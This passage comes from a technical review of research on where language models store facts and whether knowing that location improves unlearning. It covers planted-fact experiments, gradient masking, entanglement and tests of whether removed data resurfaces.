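Even an accurate account of which components a model uses could become outdated once training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and tracked which components the models used for various tasks. At each stage, they measured how much every connection between components affected the output, and added up the changes since the start. The effects of connections involving attention changed considerably, while those of connections involving MLP layers were much more stable.

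The researchers also compared training 800 located components with training 800 random ones. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, the two methods did about equally well, and both did better than training the whole model. Training fewer weights seems to have helped, regardless of their location. Located components did better than random ones when the researchers took the map from a model that had already completed the training. This supports the idea that maps become outdated, but it isn't a practical way to choose which components to train, because one has to finish the training before making the map.

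For factual knowledge, the small shifts in MLP layers should make an early map more useful. Chen and colleagues tested this with biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge:

| Components trained | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retained task |
|---|---|---|
| Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Whole model | 31.5% | 46.7% |

The questions have four choices, so guessing at random would score about 25%. Selecting located components worked slightly better than selecting random ones on both measures. But switching from the whole model to random components increased knowledge removal more than switching from random to located components did, though it somewhat reduced performance on the retained task.

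This may help explain more favourable reports. *CLUE* (2025) found that methods which locate knowledge before unlearning preserved other abilities much better than fine-tuning methods such as NPO. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from the benefit of changing fewer of them. *CLUE* left out the TOFU benchmark because TOFU requires fine-tuning that alters the circuits for other tasks. Its results therefore don't directly contradict those of Lee and colleagues.

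A site can also vary from one input to the next. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) took hidden states at the final token from a model that knew TOFU's forget set and inserted them into a model that had never seen it. The second model's accuracy on the answers' tokens rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Inserting the last layer's state guarantees 1.00, so the more informative result is that the transfer often worked at an earlier layer, which varied widely between inputs.

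Their unlearning method uses the logit lens to estimate that layer for each token and trains the model to remove the answer from the hidden state there. On the largest forget set, it scored 0.72 for forget quality in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.16 for the best alternative. In Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.16, while an older method that uses one fixed layer scored 0.37. Choosing a layer for each input can evidently help a lot, though not reliably. The method also trains every layer up to the chosen one, so its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in a few particular weights.

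All these studies leave open why a located site fails to help. The method may have found the wrong place, or the place that stores the fact may not be the best one to change. Qian and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation using facts they had planted. They could identify the storage site very accurately, but it was the better of two places to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts.

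## Does removal improve when the storage site is known for certain?

To rule out a wrong location as the reason unlearning fails, researchers need a model in which they already know where the fact is stored.

Comparing localisation methods can't establish where a fact is stored. If causal tracing points to layer 6 and neuron attribution points to layer 20, a third method may agree with one of them, but all three could be wrong. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of check as circular because it measures only whether the methods agree.

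Alternatively, an experimenter can choose some weights, freeze the rest, and train the model on a fact it has never seen. Whatever the model learns must come from changes to the chosen weights, so a later removal experiment can target exactly those. This condition is known as oracle localisation.

Planting a fact establishes where it is "stored" in only one of the three meanings of the word, namely which weights training changed. The frozen weights still help recall the fact, and changing them might still suppress it.

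### Can localisation methods find a planted sentence?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had trained only on text released before that year. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors, and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. They then tested how many of the corresponding neurons each localisation method could find:

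$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted neurons that the method selects}}{\text{all planted neurons}}$$

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, so 0.1% is about 307. A method that selects 0.5% of all the neurons at random would find one or two of those 307. A recall of 80% means finding about 246.

All five methods did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which comes from research on shrinking networks. It multiplies each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts all these numbers together, so that the model can still reproduce the sentence with as few neurons as possible. With 0.1% of the vectors planted and 0.5% selected, its recall was above 80% in three of four models. The attribution method behind knowledge neurons did worse, as did switching off neurons one at a time. Chang and colleagues suggest that these two methods did worse because they score each neuron separately.

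A method can have high recall and still select mostly the wrong neurons. If it selects five times as many neurons as the researchers used to store the sentence, at least four-fifths of its selections are wrong. An engineer who retrained all the selected neurons would mostly change neurons that had no part in learning the sentence.

The researchers also tested sentences and other sequences that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, where nobody knows the true location. They switched off the selected neurons and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the target sequence and on other memorised sequences. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B:

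| Method | Neurons switched off | Loss on the target | Loss on other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Knowledge-neuron attribution | 0.5% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a fifth as many neurons, Hard Concrete damages the target about as much as attribution does at 0.5% of neurons, and it damages the other sequences slightly less. When both methods use 0.5%, attribution seems more selective, but it also removes much less of the target.

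The methods ranked in roughly the same order on planted and natural sequences, which is some evidence that planting is a fair way to compare them. But even the best method impaired recall of related text. Switching off the neurons selected for one postal address also impaired GPT-2 XL's recall of other addresses. Either the method selected the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for several addresses, and this test can't distinguish the two.

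### Removing facts from the right vectors and from the wrong ones

Lee and colleagues, whose first experiment found that random value vectors were as good to train as located ones, used planting to rule out errors in localisation. They again used TOFU's questions about fictitious authors:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, updating all the weights. This model never saw the forget set, so it is what perfect unlearning should reproduce.
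2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They tried to remove the forget set by training either the planted vectors or an equal number of other vectors, using the same objective in both cases.

They repeated this with four objectives and five random choices of vectors. NPO and RMU appeared in the previous section. The other two are WGA, which lowers the probability of the original answers, with more weight on words the model is confident about, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". Each cell below gives the score for the planted vectors, then the score for the others. As before, higher scores are better.

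| Objective | Trade-off, LLaMA3.1-8B | Forget quality, LLaMA3.1-8B | Trade-off, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 / 0.586 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.605 / 0.609 | −13.77 / −13.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.639 / 0.638 | −14.33 / −14.19 |
| DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.568 / 0.561 | −13.52 / −13.62 |
| RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.439 / 0.437 | −13.62 / −12.95 |

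The planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. None of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With only five runs, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, especially in forget quality, which varied a lot between runs. But the average trade-off scores never differed by more than 0.007 between the two locations, whereas in LLaMA the choice of objective changed them by more than 0.1.

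Repeating the experiment with synthetic personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave the same result. The planted vectors scored 0.482 and the others 0.473 (p = 0.44).

None of the models came close to one that had never seen the forget set. Perhaps the objectives were too imprecise for the right location to help, since they only penalise certain outputs or scramble hidden states. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective in LLaMA, training the vectors so that every MLP layer's output matched that of the model from step 1. The other vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the planted ones.

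The toy model from earlier shows how this is possible. For the Space Needle, neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and neuron 2 has an activation of 1. Suppose that training changed neuron 1's value vector from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$, while neuron 2's stayed at $(1, -1)$. The layer's output went from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 5)$. One can restore the old output by undoing the change, or by leaving neuron 1 alone and setting neuron 2's value vector to $(1, -4)$:

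$$3 \times (0, 2) + 1 \times (1, -4) = (1, 2)$$

The two repairs give the same result for the Space Needle but not for other subjects. If another landmark gives the neurons activations of 1 and 2, undoing the change produces $(2, -1)$ and the second repair produces $(2, -6)$. With only two neurons, the second repair can't avoid changing the outputs for other subjects. Even if an experimenter trains only a tenth of the vectors in each layer of a large model, more than a thousand per layer can be adjusted, which leaves much more room to repair the chosen facts without disturbing others.

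The experiment shows that good forgetting scores don't require changes to the weights that learned the facts. The researchers did not train the models further to see whether the facts came back, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of repair are equally durable.

### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test. They planted the details of 1,200 invented people in two models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, and concentrated on email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers of the network. Text about a person could update only that group's weights. The models also trained on ordinary text, which could update all the weights.

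The forget set and the retain set each contained three groups, so 15% of the available weights were the correct ones to change. The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well each unlearning method targeted these weights. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct weight shows more sign of change than a randomly chosen other weight, counting ties as half. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

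They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT but restricts its edits to directions that should not change other facts. MemFlex here chooses whole modules to train instead of single value vectors, and SimNPO can train the whole model. For comparison, the researchers built OracleGrad, which receives the list of correct weights and trains only those to make the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. The table gives results for email addresses in the 1B model. "Match" is the percentage of an answer's tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

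| Method | AUC | Match on the forget set | Match on the retain set | Change in general knowledge (MMLU, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

OracleGrad has a high AUC by design, because it can change only the planted weights. The other methods' near-chance scores are also not very surprising, since the planted weights are scattered at random and every layer and every neuron contains roughly the same share. A method that chooses whole layers or modules could hardly score above 0.5, whichever ones it chose. The test shows that these methods don't find scattered weights, but not that they would miss a fact stored in one layer. Chang and colleagues got much better results with localisation methods that searched for whole neurons.

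SimNPO's score also shows that a model's outputs are weak evidence of whether unlearning changed the correct weights. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses while changing those weights hardly more than any others.

In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points depending on the type of data, while OracleGrad kept it within 1.5 points of the original. But OracleGrad wasn't always better at forgetting. On phone numbers in that model, it left 11.0% of tokens correct, compared with 1.1% for SimNPO.

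To test whether the data would resurface, the researchers trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose details the models had also memorised. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had details leaked at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

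For the numerical fields, however, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant. In one comparison, the two methods leaked the driver's licence details of exactly the same people, which suggests that some records are harder to remove whatever the method. MemFlex was an odd exception, leaking no phone numbers in the 7B model. Resisting this attack therefore does not always require knowing the storage location.

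### Why the two experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the storage site, while Boglioni and colleagues concluded that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | Whole value vectors in MLP layers | Individual weights in attention and MLP layers |
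| Planting | Fine-tuning on the forget set | Continued pretraining, mixed with ordinary text |
| Objective | The same at both locations | A different one for the oracle |
| Comparison | An equal number of other vectors | Existing methods that train other or more weights |
| Outcome | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and resurfacing |

The third and fourth rows matter most. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in where it trains, how many weights it trains, and what it trains them to do. In the 7B model, it also used half SimNPO's learning rate. Any of these differences could explain why it did less damage or leaked less. Several results in the previous section suggest that training fewer weights can help even when those weights are chosen at random.

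The obvious control would be to run OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights outside the forget groups. Boglioni and colleagues report no such control in their main results or appendices. Weights for it would have been easy to find, since 70% of those available belonged to none of the six groups.

If training random weights led to as little leakage as training the correct ones, the advantage would come from the objective or from training only a small part of the model. If it suppressed the fact equally well at first but led to more leakage later, the two studies would be consistent, because location would affect durability but not the initial answers. The second outcome seems plausible because, in the toy model, outweighing a fact leaves it in place for later training to uncover. Neither study tested this, since one had the matched locations and the other had the resurfacing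 attack.

### Confining knowledge while the model learns it

Boglioni and colleagues planted their data with a form of gradient masking, in which each piece of text updates only certain weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a stricter version to prepare a model for removal from the beginning of training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. It treats text in one of three ways:

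- Text that a classifier labels as belonging to the topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text that clearly doesn't belong to the topic passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text updates the whole model as usual.

After training, the engineer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The second rule makes this safe. An engineer who knew which weights Boglioni and colleagues had planted their data in still couldn't safely delete them, because those weights also contribute to everything else the model does.

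In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared the result with training without biology articles, and with training that also left out the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each model's loss (its average error in predicting text) as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

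| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve weights, then delete them | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leave out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leave out neighbouring subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also somewhat weakened everything else the model knew. Filtering improved general knowledge because the researchers replaced the filtered-out articles with more training on other subjects.

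The removal was also durable. The researchers trained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until their biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. This took 350 steps after masking, compared with 50 after unlearning with RMU. The filtered models took 325 and 350 steps, so the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had seen few or no biology articles. However, when the comparison started from models with equal general knowledge, the masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model trained without biology articles, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

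Masking has one advantage that filtering lacks, which is that it tolerates missed labels. In a second experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could update the whole model. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

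$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Once labelled Spanish text has shaped the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text apparently tends to update them too. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

Before the deletion, the model's compute penalty on biology was already 85%, so the small reserved part had never learned the subject well. The results therefore don't show a model losing good knowledge of biology. This matters to a developer who wants to give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and some shared weights, cut the penalty before deletion to 30%. After deletion the penalty was 88%, so the removal was somewhat less thorough than filtering.

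The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predict text rather than what the models can do. They also tried to remove broad subjects such as biology, which cover far more than a single fact.

### Does shared structure make removal costlier?

The reserved weights suggest another reason why removal is often imprecise. Even a fact whose location is known exactly may share weights or internal representations with knowledge that should stay, which researchers call entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used masking to vary the degree of entanglement.

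The researchers trained six models with the same design as the Wikipedia model above, but turned masking on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They then measured how far apart each model's final hidden states were for biology text and other text, without deleting the reserved weights. The separation grew with more masking, most sharply between 40% and 60%.

They then tried to unlearn biology from each model with three methods that used no information about the reserved weights. They compared how much loss on other text had risen by the time biology loss had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, it rose about a quarter as much in the models with the most separation as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which retrains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their starting values, the rise was only 1.3 times smaller and the results overlapped.

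For subjects close to biology, WGA again did about a quarter as much damage in the separated models. RMU showed no clear pattern for these subjects, perhaps because it did little damage in any of the models.

This is good evidence that how a model is trained affects how cleanly knowledge can be removed later, but weaker evidence about entanglement itself. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change other properties of the model too. One is location, because masking concentrates biology in a small set of weights as well as separating it from other subjects. Another is how much the model learned. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model was poor at biology even before deletion, and biology might be easier to remove from a model that knows less of it. Measuring each model against its own starting loss only partly corrects for this.

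### How natural is a planted fact?

All of these experiments artificially restrict which weights can store the planted fact. In ordinary pretraining, every weight can change in response to every piece of text, and the evidence for alternative paths suggests that a model may be able to retrieve one fact in several ways. Because training leaves no copy of a planted fact in other weights, it should be unusually easy to remove by targeting the right place. This makes the lack of any benefit in Lee and colleagues' experiment more surprising. It also means that OracleGrad's success may overstate what perfect localisation could achieve with natural facts.

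The planted sites are also chosen at random, which spreads facts about a landmark over the network, whereas pretraining might put them in early MLP layers because later layers use them. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of the value vectors partly because the model could still learn about as well as with full training, but they say it is unclear whether their findings extend to models trained without restrictions.

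The amount of repetition differs too. Chang and colleagues trained on one sentence until the model could recite it, which is closer to memorising a string of words than to learning a fact that holds under any phrasing. Boglioni and colleagues came closer to ordinary pretraining by presenting their data as articles, forum posts, reviews and other forms, alongside 4.3 billion tokens of general text. But they also used 3.4 billion tokens of personal data and questions about it. If all of that concerned the 1,200 invented people, the model saw about 2.8 million tokens about each of them, far more than it would see about most real people's phone numbers.

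Even so, the restricted models memorised less than unrestricted ones. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights instead of 5%, neither model learned the data well enough to be useful. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data might do better to confine it to part of the model from the start.
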